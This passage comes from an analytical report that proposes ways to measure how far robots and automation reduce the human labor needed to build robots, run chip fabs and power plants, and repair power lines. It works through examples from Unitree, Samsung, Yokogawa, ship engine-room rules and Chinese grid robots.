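| Robots built per worker | Working life | Repair staff | Working robots per person |
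|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 years | None | 100 |
| 20 | 5 years | 1 per 50 robots | 33 |
| 1 | 5 years | 1 per 50 robots | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1 week | None | 0.4 |

The last row fits Lee's example from the *Asterisk* conversation with Cotra, in which a robot works for a week before a motor in its elbow grinds down and it has to go back to the factory. If the company scraps each robot, then even at 20 robots per worker it needs two or three people to keep a single robot in service. Repairing the elbow takes less labor, but if that takes a technician one working day a week, *m* is 0.2 and one worker can keep at most five robots in service. Automating the factory wouldn't raise that limit, because it comes from the labor needed for repairs.

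The economics are similarly sensitive to how quickly robots wear out. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that broke permanently after one week would have earned back about a sixth of its price.

Durable robots also weaken a strike. If robots last five years and their ages are evenly spread, the fleet would take two and a half years to shrink by half after all its builders stopped work. A strike by repair workers would take effect much sooner if the robots needed attention every week, but would have almost no effect if they needed it once a year.

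None of this accounts for how useful the robots are. Lee concedes that cheap, very reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. He sees some room to trade quality for larger numbers and lower cost. Binder similarly notes that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. So a rise in *q* for crude robots could matter a great deal if the robots keep working.

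### Robots shipped and robots promised

An estimate of *q* from news reports depends on which robots are counted. Unitree's prospectus supports three totals for its humanoids in 2025: 5,716 built, 5,511 shipped and 5,215 sold. Shipments exceed sales because some customers had not yet accepted their deliveries. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) gives 6,500 for the same year.

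The figures for 2026 differ much more. Gasgoo reports that Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total by August 12. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers' Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026) reports that the company delivered 18,000 in the first seven months of the year, which looks like the same total assigned to the wrong period. Subtracting pre-2026 output from Gasgoo's total leaves about 11,700 built in 2026 by mid-August, a pace of roughly 19,000 a year. Using Yicai Global's figure would give about 31,000 a year and make *q* more than 60% too high.

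Announced capacity is further still from actual output:

| Maker | Recent output | Plans and orders |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 5,716 humanoids built in 2025 | Factory for 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 four-legged robots a year |
| UBTech | 921 full-size humanoids sold in the first half of 2026 | |
| Agility Robotics | About 150 humanoids shipped in 2025 | Orders for about 1,000 over several years |
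| Figure | About 150 humanoids shipped in 2025 | |
| Tesla | Humanoids mainly for its own development and testing | Capacity for 1 million humanoids a year |

The figures for Agility and Figure are industry estimates that neither company has confirmed. Dividing Tesla's planned million robots by the number of people now working on its robot would give a very large but meaningless ratio, because it compares planned output with current staff.

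The table also leaves out most of the robots that already do factory work, which are arms fixed to a floor or bench. Rokae, a Chinese company that makes industrial arms and newer AI-driven robots, sold more than 13,000 robots of all kinds in the first half of 2026. Gasgoo reports that Unitree shipped 5,900 humanoids, less than half as many. Fanuc, a large Japanese maker of industrial arms, has used robots to help build robots for decades, in factories that can run for long periods with nobody present. An average over arms and humanoids would mostly reflect the arms, so the two need separate ratios.

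Official statistics don't measure robots built per robot-building worker. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts how many industrial robots companies install each year. Its best-known ratio, robot density, divides the number of robots in use by the number of manufacturing workers. This measures how much a country's factories use robots, so a country could score highly without building any.

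### Whether humanoids are the sign to watch

Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine" because he expects specialized machines to keep needing people beside them. If the number of humanoids grew rapidly, even if they were "not amazing", he would take it as a sign that self-sufficient AI could come relatively soon. Cotra would count the spread of any kind of automation.

Lee's sign would be more reliable if it counted only humanoids that do paid work a person would otherwise do. By one reading, the sign has already appeared, since Unitree shipped 537 humanoids in 2024 and ten times as many in 2025, and makers worldwide shipped about 19,100 in the first half of 2026. But these robots mostly don't do jobs. Unitree's direct customers are mainly technology companies, research institutes and universities, and the company acknowledges in its prospectus that most humanoids on the market are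 still in trials to find uses for them. It also warns that short-lived demand, such as robot rental, may be cooling. Output could collapse because fewer people wanted robots to dance at events, even if the robots themselves kept improving.

There is also a good case that humanoids could stay rare while leverage fell. Microsoft's researchers preferred small specialized machines for data-center repair. Binder expects a fast-growing automated economy to rely on robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), a more technical account of the same calculation, uses humanoids only as a cautious assumption. It points out that anyone automating deliveries would build driverless vans rather than humanoid drivers.

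Measuring embodied labor avoids part of this disagreement because the measure doesn't depend on the shape of the machine. If a specialized robot in a motor factory needs a person to bring it parts, that person's work counts toward the embodied labor of the motor and of every robot containing it. Embodied labor falls by the same amount whether a humanoid or a conveyor belt takes over that work. But the measure covers only the making of robots, so Lee's worry still applies to people who feed and fix machines elsewhere in the stack.

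Cotra and Lee also disagree about the prospects for tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra can imagine very capable AI directing laboratory work that leads to them, and she doesn't think anyone can put a very low probability on this. Lee thinks the technology might take decades to develop. No robot count or factory headcount would give warning of it.

### What the ratio implies about growth

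If only people build robots and the workforce stays fixed, the fleet eventually stops growing. With 10,000 workers, an embodied *q* of 1 and robots that last five years, it levels off at 50,000 robots, because every new robot then replaces a worn-out one.

That changes once robots can do the builders' work. Suppose each robot does a fraction *w* of what a person does, and all of them build more robots. Ignoring repair, each robot then builds *qwT* others in its lifetime. The fleet can grow without extra people if this number is above 1, but can't sustain itself if it is below 1. With *q* at 1 and *T* at five years, robots would need to be at least 20% as productive as people to sustain the fleet. At 50%, the fleet would double about every 2.3 years.

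At a rough estimate of three humanoids per worker-year and an assumed life of three years, Unitree's humanoids would pass the threshold if each could do about 11% of a person's work across the whole supply chain, from mining to chipmaking. They would have to reach 11% in every kind of work. Robots that did half of the assembly but none of the chipmaking could not produce any new robots without people.

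The formula also assumes that labor is the only limit, but robots need factories, machine tools and power to build anything. Binder's calculation includes these. It estimates how fast an industrial system using American production methods from 2017 could reproduce itself if machines had replaced all human labor. Physical output would double roughly every year. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* finds that even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, output would double in just over two years. It cites similar estimates, including one from 2025 by Davidson and Hadshar of the research organization Forethought. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models and reaches the same qualitative conclusion, that growth would rise dramatically if machines could fully automate production and so replicate themselves.

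These estimates describe what would follow full automation, so they can't be used to predict when it will come. They may also miss bottlenecks. In the comments on the technical account, one reader argued that chip production could hold everything up because it is complex and slow to expand. The reply was that chips are a small part of the physical capital involved and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times, but that a bottleneck might still be hidden inside one of the table's broader industries.

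Binder's treatment of incomplete automation matters most for leverage. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twenty-fold, and *q* with it, before more workers were needed, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. But a strike by the people doing that task would stop production. A rapid rise in *q* is therefore good evidence that the robot supply is about to grow, but much weaker evidence that it has stopped depending on people.

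### The best form of the measure

The most informative version combines building, wear, repair and usefulness into a single number, the human work that it takes to get one person's worth of work from robots:

$$h = \frac{\lambda/T + m}{w}$$

Here *λ* is a robot's embodied labor, *T* its working life, *m* the repair labor it needs each year, and *w* the share of a person's work it does. If *h* is above 1, the robots use more human work than they replace. If *h* is 0.01, one person can sustain robots that do the work of a hundred people.

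For a Unitree humanoid that lasts three years and shares a technician with 49 others, the numerator is about 0.12, so the robot would have to do at least an eighth of a person's work to save any labor. Most humanoids today are research tools or entertainment, so their *h* is probably well above 1. For industrial arms it is probably well below 1, since manufacturers have long bought them to save labor. As with data-center repairs, a low figure wouldn't prove that people were dispensable, so it should be reported with a list of the parts and repairs that no machine has yet completed without a person. The list should include chips and the machines that make them.

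Multiplying out the numerator also estimates one part of Cotra's minimum workforce. If the AI stack relied on ten million robots like the Unitree humanoid above, keeping them in service would take about 1.2 million people. A fall in that number would be more informative than a rise in *q*, because it would reflect longer-lasting robots and easier repairs as well as more automated factories.

Robot makers could report most of the data for this measure every year: robots built, hours worked by their own staff and contractors, spending on parts, and the robots' average working life. Outsiders can make a rougher estimate from company filings. Unitree's planned factory, which the company expects to take two years to build, will be a useful test. At the 2025 rate of 36 robots per production or contract worker, making 190,000 robots a year would take about 5,300 people. If Unitree runs the factory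 at full output with a few hundred people, without buying a larger share of its parts ready-made, machines will have taken over much of the assembly.

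## Unattended hours in chip fabs and power plants

Fanuc, the Japanese maker of industrial arms, has run robot factories with nobody on the floor since the early 2000s. Press reports at the time described robots building about 50 other robots a day, for up to 30 days without supervision. Researchers could measure the rest of the AI stack in the same way, by counting *unattended hours*, the time a facility runs with nobody on site touching it. Fabs and power plants already keep shift records, so these hours would be easy to count.

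Fanuc's 30 days without supervision are impressive, but they are weak evidence that the factory could run unsupervised for a second month. At 50 robots a day, one run would produce 1,500 robots. People had to supply the parts and find room for the finished robots, and technicians had to service the machines between runs.

### Four meanings of "unattended"

Operators use the word for at least four situations:

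| Meaning | Who may still be working | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the floor | Engineers in a control room next door | A ship's engine room during a staffed watch |
| Nobody on site | Operators in another city | A remotely run hydroelectric plant |
| Nobody watching | People on call, who come when an alarm sounds | A ship's engine room while the engineers sleep |
| Nobody needed before the next planned stop | Nobody | Microsoft's sealed tube of servers on the seabed |

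A facility can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. A ship's engines may run unwatched at night while the engineers sleep a minute away. A remote hydro plant has nobody on site, but an operator elsewhere may be watching it all day.

Suppose that in a 30-day month (720 hours), technicians at a gas-fired power plant work on the machinery for 20 hours. A site manager is present for eight hours on each of 22 working days, including whenever the technicians come, and an operator in another city monitors the plant throughout. The plant could truthfully report 700 unattended hours if "unattended" means that no one is on the plant floor, 544 if it means that no one is on site, and none if remote staff count as attending. A published figure therefore needs a stated rule on whether remote staff count.

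Human physical leverage depends on whether a plant needs anyone before its next planned stop. The other three meanings of "unattended" describe where people are, which a company can get from its time sheets. To find out whether a plant needs people, the company has to know which jobs can't wait for that stop.

### Record runs and typical runs

Companies tend to announce their longest run, which is a poor measure of how long a plant usually runs without human intervention. Suppose a plant's last ten runs between interventions lasted 6, 9, 12, 14, 20, 22, 30, 41, 60 and 700 hours. The record is 700 hours, but the median is 21, and six of the ten runs ended within a day.

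Records also get longer just because a company has more runs to choose from. If interventions happen at random, with an average gap of $\mu$ hours, the longest of $n$ runs will on average last

$$\mu\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The expected longest gap is about 2.9 times the average gap for ten runs and 7.5 times for a thousand. A company that opened many identical plants could more than double its record without improving any of them. The median gap would stay at about 0.7 times the average.

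The median can also mislead, because technicians who come every morning out of habit limit every run to a day, even at a plant that could go a month without them. An operator should count only interventions that were needed to keep output from falling. When a planned stop ends a run, the recorded time is only a minimum, because the plant might have kept running without help.

### What people still do in a fab

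In a leading fab, people rarely handle wafers during normal production. The wafers travel in sealed boxes, usually 25 to a box. Dispatching software selects the next machine for each box, an overhead carrier takes the box there, and the machine loads the right settings for that step. Other software compares measurements from recent wafers with their targets and makes small corrections.

The work left for people is mostly maintaining the machines and supplying what they consume. ETNews's *삼성 "반도체 공장 무인화"… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026), a report in a Korean technology newspaper, lists equipment maintenance, parts supply and facility management as jobs that still need people at Samsung's fabs. To clean an etching machine, for example, a technician lets air into its vacuum chamber, opens it, removes the worn or coated parts, wipes the walls and installs replacement parts. The technician then pumps the air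 out and runs test wafers to check that the machine is ready for production.

People also deal with faults, such as a wafer shattering inside a machine. When the share of working chips falls, process engineers find out why and change the settings. Outside the clean room, crews replace gas cylinders and maintain the systems that supply chemicals and very pure water.

A fab contains so many machines that hands-on service almost never stops. If a fab had 1,000 machines and each needed service once every 30 days, somebody would have to start a service every 43 minutes on average. A typical machine could therefore run untouched for a month, while the fab would rarely be unattended for more than an hour or two.

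If everyone left this fab, half of the machines would be overdue for service after 15 days, but production could stop much sooner. If five steps each relied on a single machine, the first of those machines would be due for service after five days on average. Some machines would probably keep working past their due date, but they might make more defective chips.

Fabs also need longer unattended runs than other factories to show that they can operate without people. The most advanced chips take about three months to make, so a fab that ran unattended for 700 hours, a third of that time, would not have shown that it could make even one from start to finish.

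### How many people fabs employ, and what Samsung plans

A large new fab has a permanent staff of one or two thousand. TSMC said in 2024 that its three planned fabs in Arizona would employ about 6,000 people directly, and Intel said in 2022 that its first two in Ohio would employ 3,000. These figures exclude many of the specialists that equipment makers send to install and repair their machines. If each round-the-clock post requires about four workers, a fab with a staff of 2,000 might have 500 people on site at a time. Samsung claimed that it would need 7,087 people a day during a strike just to protect its plants and wafers, which suggests that its fabs are far from running unattended.

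Samsung also has the most explicit plans to change this. Samsung (2026) announced on March 1 that it would move all its manufacturing to "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. In September, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company had formed a group to put robots in its fabs. The group is expected to start with preventive maintenance, the routine servicing that still depends heavily on engineers. According to ETNews, Samsung plans to choose robot suppliers by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and start using the robots in fabs in 2028.

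That leaves at most three years between the first robots and the end of 2030. Meta's data-center robots were still in trials after more than a year of practice on cables. Opening a vacuum chamber without contaminating it is probably harder than reseating a plug. Samsung could meet its 2030 goal as announced by using software to plan production and check quality while people still clean the chambers.

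Much of the work so far is preparation. NVIDIA has described a live digital model of a Samsung fab, used for planning, logistics and spotting anomalies, as "a significant step toward a fully autonomous fab". *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the three largest memory-chip makers are also working on a common way to charge mobile robots, which would let a fab mix robots from different makers without separate chargers for each. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported in November that the humanoid robot Atlas was going to a chip factory for the first time, for real-world testing. None of this shows that a robot can service a chipmaking machine, but rival companies have little reason to agree on chargers unless they expect to buy many robots.

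Some coverage presents Samsung's plan as a response to its workers' leverage. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, links the plan to the union's fight over bonuses. The title of TechNews's *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子* (2026) roughly means that strikes will no longer have Samsung by the throat. The timing only partly fits this explanation, because Samsung announced its 2030 goal more than seven weeks before the April walkout that cut its output. The dispute may still have made the plan more urgent. If so, workers can lose their leverage sooner by using it, because the company learns from each strike how much it loses by depending on them.

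Uko (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*, attributes the wider push for automation to another motive, the desire for more productivity from existing fabs. Lee wasn't sure that labor limits chip production, but chipmakers seem to expect automation to raise output at least somewhat.

In 2024 Intel joined more than a dozen Japanese companies in a project that aims to automate the packaging and testing of finished chips by 2028. Packaging has traditionally needed more manual work than printing circuits, and a count of unattended hours that covered only the clean room would leave out that work.

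### Power plants

Some power plants rarely have visitors, while others cannot legally run without people. The table gives typical arrangements, which vary a lot between sites.

| Plant | Who controls it | Typical hands-on work |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | Software, with remote staff | A few visits a year, plus repairs |
| Hydro | Often a distant control center | Inspections every few days or weeks |
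| Gas turbine | Remote staff at many small plants, a local crew at most large ones | Frequent checks, with a first major inspection after about 8,000 running hours |
| Nuclear | Licensed operators in the plant's own control room | Continuous, with refueling every 18 to 24 months |

US regulations require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running. A plant with a single reactor in operation needs at least four licensed operators on site. Its unattended hours are therefore always zero, however well its machinery works. Canada also requires licensed control-room staff, so a reactor at the Darlington plant in Ontario had no unattended hours even though it ran for 1,106 days without stopping, until 2021.

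If a reactor's unattended hours are set at zero because the law requires operators to be present, the figure doesn't show how long the reactor would run if they left. A rule change could raise the figure at once, without any new machinery. The law still gives operators leverage because walking out could force a legally required shutdown, but only while somebody enforces the rule.

Counting unattended hours at the plant also ignores fuel. A reactor holds enough for at least 18 months. A gas turbine usually has no stored fuel, so it stops soon after pipeline pressure drops, even if nobody has needed to visit it for weeks. The people who can stop it soonest may work at a gas field or compressor station hundreds of miles away. Solar and hydro plants need no fuel deliveries, but a data center that runs all night can't rely on solar panels without batteries or another power source.

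The COVID-19 pandemic forced electricity companies to decide which people they couldn't do without. In March 2020, the organization that runs New York State's grid asked for volunteers to live at its two control centers, away from their families, and 37 did. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission let nuclear plants apply for temporary permission to schedule workers for up to 86 hours a week. At that rate, two people can fill a round-the-clock post that normally takes about four. Some nuclear plants also postponed inspections planned for their refueling shutdowns.

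These choices separate work that can't wait an hour from work that can wait months. They also show how small an essential group can be over a short period, since 37 people kept the control rooms running for a state of about 20 million. But the group could be that small only because thousands of others kept working in power plants and on repair crews. And because the companies worked hard to keep every essential post filled, the pandemic provides no evidence of how long the system would have run with those posts empty.

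### Ships that leave their engines alone

Shipping has had rules for unattended machinery for more than fifty years. The *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), from the IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, covered fire detection and other safeguards for engine rooms that crews leave empty. Today's international rule requires safety "equivalent to that of a ship having the machinery spaces manned", as quoted in *Unattended machinery spaces* by DNV, a classification society that inspects ships and certifies that they meet technical standards.

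The Croatian Register of Shipping's *Rules for the Classification of Ships* (2020) distinguishes between kinds of absence that a simple count of unattended hours would combine. The grade AUT 1 is for ships with nobody in the engine room or at the main control station. AUT 2 is for ships whose engine room is empty while someone keeps a permanent watch at the main control station. AUT 3 is mainly for smaller ships with simpler machinery, and allows brief servicing no more than once every 12 hours.

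Even on an AUT 1 ship, an engineer is always nearby. Alarms sound on the bridge, in the dining room and in the cabins of the chief engineer and the engineer on duty. The US Coast Guard's *Additional requirements for periodically unattended machinery plants* (2011) emphasizes systems that act automatically "until the crew can take action". If the main power fails, for example, another source must restore it within 30 seconds. If nobody acknowledges an alarm in the time an engineer needs to respond, another alarm summons help.

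The rules tie the length of an absence to how long the machinery can safely go unattended. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Technical regulation on the construction and equipment, etc. of passenger ships* (2002) requires the wells that collect leaking water to be large enough for normal drainage during the whole unattended period. If a pipe bursts at the largest seawater inlet, the water must take more than ten minutes to reach the platform from which the crew closes the valves. Data center staff also have limited time to respond to a failure. At Microsoft's data center in Sydney in 2023, three staff couldn't restart the chillers before the halls overheated.

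The crew also has to prepare for each absence. Under the Coast Guard rule, which was still in force in February 2026 according to the regulations website CustomsMobile, the crew must log a checklist before leaving to confirm that the daily maintenance is done. A checklist in the International Chamber of Shipping's *Engine Room Procedures Guide* includes putting the emergency generator on automatic, clearing everyone out and locking the entrances. If engineers work in the engine room for eight hours a day, it is unattended for 480 hours in a 30-day month, or two-thirds of the time. Each unattended run lasts at most 16 hours and follows a day of human work.

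A fab or power plant could also have more unattended hours because it is short of staff, even if its machines are no better. The Netherlands Shipping Inspectorate has simpler requirements for some small ships because they couldn't staff the engine room continuously under acceptable working conditions. These ships leave their engines unattended partly because they have too few people to watch them.

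Ships offer a good model for checking such claims. The Dutch inspectorate requires crews to test the equipment used for unattended running, once every four months, and to keep the evidence on board. DNV says its surveyors, who visit once a year, can't test every sensor and alarm, so they use the crew's records to decide what to check. Outsiders could inspect an unattended fab in much the same way, with a written definition of unattended running, regular tests and a visiting surveyor. Large cargo ships still carry engineers after half a century under these rules, so permission to leave machinery unattended at night has not quickly led to ships running without people.

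### Thirty-five days in a chemical plant

Yokogawa (2022) describes how AI controlled the valves of a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Yokogawa, a Japanese control-equipment company, and the chemical maker JSR announced this more broadly, as AI running a chemical plant by itself. The AI had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible. Experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand because ordinary control software couldn't handle this part of the plant, particularly when rain or snow suddenly changed the temperature.

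The AI learned in a simulator based on the plant's design. The companies then compared its decisions with past operating records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. During the trial, the plant's existing safety systems remained in place and people monitored the column. Yokogawa said of the human role, "Only monitoring was needed; basically, no human intervention was required."

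The trial therefore logged 840 hours in which the AI did the operators' work on one column, but the plant was not unattended during those hours. The AI did no physical maintenance, and the plant later closed for scheduled repairs. The same AI model then resumed control of the column without retraining, even though the repairs had included modifications to the plant. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI ran the column for almost a year in total, through outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and used 40% less steam than manual control. The plant's owner then adopted it permanently.

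This is good evidence that AI can take over some decisions that used to depend on experience. AI has become far more capable since 2022, so control-room work may now be easier to automate than the trial suggests. But even if AI replaced every control-room operator at a chemical plant, fab or power station, the facility would run only until its next unavoidable repair.

### If every chip worker vanished

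Restarting a stopped facility can take knowledge that nobody needed while it was running. This is why Lee thinks the fabs might stay shut for decades if every chip worker vanished. The people left behind would be physically able to do the work, but they would lack *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that skilled workers have but have never written down.

Cotra and Lee discussed two ways around this. Companies can train AI on the technicians' jobs, but only while the experts are still there. An AI could also work the jobs out from textbooks and experiments, even if all the experts had gone, but it would have to be a much more capable learner.

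Samsung is already collecting some of the data that companies would need to train AI to do technicians' jobs. According to TechNews, Samsung shares live production data with its equipment and parts suppliers through a platform, as a basis for an AI system that could one day run an unmanned fab. Such data would show that a machine's pressure drifted and which setting an engineer then changed, but it might not show why the engineer suspected a loose seal or how the seal felt when properly in place.

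Yokogawa's trial gives some support to the idea that AI could work out such jobs for itself. The AI learned, mainly by practicing in a simulator, to do what veteran operators did by judgment. However, the project took 18 months for one column, and veterans, who would be absent in Lee's scenario, were there to check the results.

Experiments in a fab can also be slow. An AI could run many side by side and learn from test wafers within hours or days, but faults that appear only late in production would take longer to find. If a fault showed up only in finished chips that took three months to make, the AI would get four rounds of results a year. Tacit knowledge seems more likely to delay capable AI systems than to stop them, but neither forecaster offers data on how long the delay would be. Lee said he didn't know enough about the chip industry to have a strong view, and acknowledged that some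 AI might already have the information the others needed.

If an AI learned everything that a fab's technicians know, it could direct newcomers through the repairs. The technicians would lose much of their leverage, because the company could replace them with almost anyone. Unattended hours would not measure this loss, since people would still enter the fab as often as before. Researchers could test for it directly by asking people who had never worked in a fab to clean a machine and return it to production with only an AI to guide them. The share of attempts that succeed would show how much of the technicians' knowledge the AI had acquired.

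### Seven hundred hours, then a clogged filter

The gas plant that runs unattended for 700 hours a month could still shut down for good within six weeks of its staff leaving. Its turbine draws air through a filter that clogs after about 1,000 running hours. Technicians change the filter every four weeks, which takes two hours. If everyone left just after a change, the plant would run normally for more than five weeks, then shut down late in the sixth week when the airflow dropped too low. Spare filters on site would not prevent this, because nobody would be there to fit them.

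That is the plant's best case. If everyone left just before a filter change, it would have only about two weeks. If they left at a random point, it would last four weeks on average. In general, let $L_k$ be how long the plant can run after someone does task $k$, and $P_k$ the usual time between one occasion and the next. The shortest time the plant could last is then

$$T_{\text{min}} = \min_k\,(L_k - P_k)$$

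For this invented plant, the calculation might look like this:

| Task | Usual interval | Plant can run for | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the air filter | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Top up the lubricating oil | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Clean the cooling-water strainer | 8 weeks | 20 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Inspect the burners | 48 weeks | 70 weeks | 22 weeks |

A machine that changed filters by itself would raise the shortest survival time from two weeks to six, but would add only about two unattended hours a month. If the manager hired a contractor to do 16 hours of other work off site, unattended hours would rise from 700 to 716, but the plant would not last any longer.

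The two measures can move in opposite directions. If technicians changed the filter every week, they would spend about six more hours a month at the plant, and its unattended hours would fall to about 694. But the filter would never be more than a week old, so its margin would rise from two weeks to five, and the plant would be better prepared to lose its technicians.

The table assumes that the remote operator stays. Suppose false alarms shut the turbine down every ten days on average, and the operator has to restart it. If the operator left too, the plant would run for only about ten days on average, even with a filter that never clogged.

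### The best form of the measure

The most useful figure for a fab or power plant would be the shortest time it could survive with nobody on site or watching remotely. The operator would calculate this from a list of critical tasks, showing how often people do each one and how long it can wait. The operator would also publish the median time between necessary interventions, counting remote ones separately, so that outsiders could compare the calculation with actual events. For random faults, the operator could use the time by which one run in ten has needed a person.

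The list should include restarting the facility, because a single false alarm could permanently stop a plant that can run for two months but can't restart by itself. It should also include fuel, gases and chemicals, with the number of days that on-site supplies would last.

If surveyors checked maintenance records, as they do on ships, operators could report how long a fab or power plant can run unattended and still protect their trade secrets. Without such reports, outsiders have to rely on staffing rules, union agreements and job advertisements for night-shift technicians, which show where people work but not how long the plant could run without them.

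With current technology, the shortest time a large fab could run unattended is probably between hours and days, because so many of its machines and supplies need attention. A well-kept hydro or solar plant might last for weeks or months. These are guesses based on how the facilities work, since no operator is known to publish such figures.

Samsung's evaluation of maintenance robots in 2027 could provide a better measure for fabs. It should report the share of cleaning jobs that the robots complete, from opening the chamber to producing good wafers again, without anyone entering the room or controlling them from outside.

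## Autonomous repair of power lines and substations

A power plant that ran for months without people would be little use to a data center if the line between them came down. People still mend most power lines by hand, and the fourth indicator is the share of that work that machines do on their own. News about grid robots and "self-healing" grids can make the share look higher than it is, because it often combines three activities:

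- *Inspection* means finding out what is damaged or about to fail.
- *Switching* means isolating a fault and sending power around it. Engineers call the automatic version fault location, isolation and service restoration, or FLISR.
- *Field repair* means physically mending or replacing the broken equipment.

### One fallen line

Suppose a line supplies 2,000 customers in four sections of 500, with remote-controlled switches between sections. A tree breaks the wire in the second section. A circuit breaker at the substation trips, and all 2,000 customers lose power. Sensors show where the fault is. Software opens the switches on both sides of it, turns the breaker back on to supply the first section, and connects the third and fourth sections to a neighboring line. Two minutes after the tree fell, 1,500 customers have power again.

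At dawn, a drone photographs the damage, but the wire is still on the ground. The other 500 customers have no power until a crew clears the tree and joins the ends of the wire, five hours after the break.

Switching also uses up spare routes, which only repairs can restore. Suppose a data center has two separate lines, either of which can supply the whole site, and each line breaks once every two years on average. On average, it will take about 730 years for both lines to be down at once if crews mend every break in about a day, but three years if nobody mends anything. These figures assume that the lines fail independently, but a single storm can bring down both.

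Machines already do much of the inspection. In the Chinese province of Hunan, drones patrol all lines of 35 kilovolts and above on preset routes, at least five times as efficiently as people, according to the newspaper 湖南日报 (2026). In the city of Kunming, a snake-shaped robot finds its own way past obstacles as it checks 10-kilovolt lines (Xinhua, *Meet snake-shaped robot patrolling China's power lines*, 2026). Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public power company, has drones that land on live lines and measure the electrical resistance of suspect joints (The Safety Mag, *Hydro-Québec turns to drones, AI and robots to keep workers safe*). In Pittsburgh, Duquesne Light's drones also assess storm damage (T&D World, *DLC Integrates Robotics and Physical AI for a Smarter, Safer Power Grid*).

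None of these machines repairs the faults it finds. A new Chinese robot can test a string of 35 insulators on a 500-kilovolt line in six minutes, with the power on and without anyone climbing the tower. 科技日报 (2026), a Chinese science newspaper, reports that the robot identifies faulty insulators with over 95% accuracy, but replacing them is a separate job.

Purchases of grid robots are weak evidence about repair. *China plans to invest billions on a robot army* (Yang, 2026) reports that State Grid, which runs the grid in 26 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan (about $1 billion). About 5,000 of them were robot dogs for inspection.

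### Five repairs, from a branch to a transformer

Clearing a branch is probably the easiest repair, because the robot only has to reach it, cut it and let it fall. State Grid has used robots to trim trees near live lines in Xinjiang since July 2022, as Zhuang and Pang reported in *Robots make State Grid more efficient in Xinjiang* (2024). In Heilongjiang, nine of its local units have two-armed robots that trim branches, connect wires and replace surge arresters, which protect equipment from lightning. A worker on the ground steers the robot with a tablet, according to 快科技's *不惧10千伏高压 国家电网双臂机器人实现带电接引* (2026). Removing a whole tree that has fallen across a line is a much bigger job.

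Replacing an insulator, which holds the wire and keeps its current out of the pole, is harder because the robot has to support the wire while it removes the old insulator and fits a new one. On August 25, 2025, workers in Zhenjiang used a robot to replace a damaged insulator on a 10-kilovolt line in 20 minutes. China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025) reports that the robot can locate wires and plan its own movements, but people on the ground still controlled it.

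To splice a broken conductor, a crew has to find both ends, which may be tangled in a tree, pull them together against the tension of the line, and press a metal sleeve over the joint. The closest robots regularly come to this is attaching an extra wire to a line that is still hanging. *视频｜太高效了！智能机器人8分钟完成电力作业* (李, 2026) describes a robot that did this in eight minutes in Beijing in June 2026, after workers handed it the wire.

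Two Hydro-Québec robots, LineScout and LineROVer, can make minor repairs to live lines (Hydro-Québec's *Advanced Robotics for Optimizing Asset Management*). People operate LineROVer remotely, and its first job was removing ice (Hydro-Québec's *Inspection and maintenance innovations for overhead power distribution equipment*). A robot that travels along a wire is better suited to finding damage early than to repairing a fallen wire.

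Setting a new pole is heavier work. A wooden pole can be 12 meters long and weigh half a ton. Machines dig the hole and lift the pole, but a person operates them while others guide the pole into place and move every wire across from the old one. Some American crews use a remotely controlled arm on a truck to hold live wires out of the way while they replace the pole.

The hardest job is replacing a large transformer, which can weigh hundreds of tons. The power company may have to wait years for a new one. A crew then has to bring it in on special vehicles, assemble it, fill it with oil and test it. So far, robots do only small parts of substation work. *'Black technology' ensures power grid security during peak summer period* (China Daily, 2025) describes a robot in Zhenjiang that stripped, welded and checked control cables during a renovation. A draft standard from the China Electrotechnical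 Society covers robots that disconnect and reconnect live wires in substations. Even if robots could do the whole job on site, they would still need a new transformer, so the people who build transformers would keep some leverage over the grid.

### How much help the robots need

The largest public count of jobs done by robots comes from YIJIAHE, a Chinese company that makes robots for *live-line work*, or work on lines that still carry power. Its robots have completed more than 80,000 tasks in six years across 19 provinces and municipalities, according to Gasgoo's *YIJIAHE, Huawei Cloud Launch Z200Pro Live-Line Distribution Network Robot* (2026). That averages about 13,000 a year, while the power company in Hunan province alone did about 90,000 live-line jobs in 2025.

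Those numbers allow a rough estimate of the robots' share of live-line work. State Grid supplies more than 1.1 billion people, according to 国家电网's *社会责任报告 2025* (2026), and Hunan has about 65 million. If the rest of State Grid's territory needs as much live-line work per person as Hunan, the total is about 1.5 million jobs a year, and YIJIAHE's robots have done just under 1% of them on average. The current share is probably higher, because the number of robots has grown and other companies make them too. But many live-line jobs aren't repairs, such as connecting new customers and fitting grounding rings, which make later maintenance safer.

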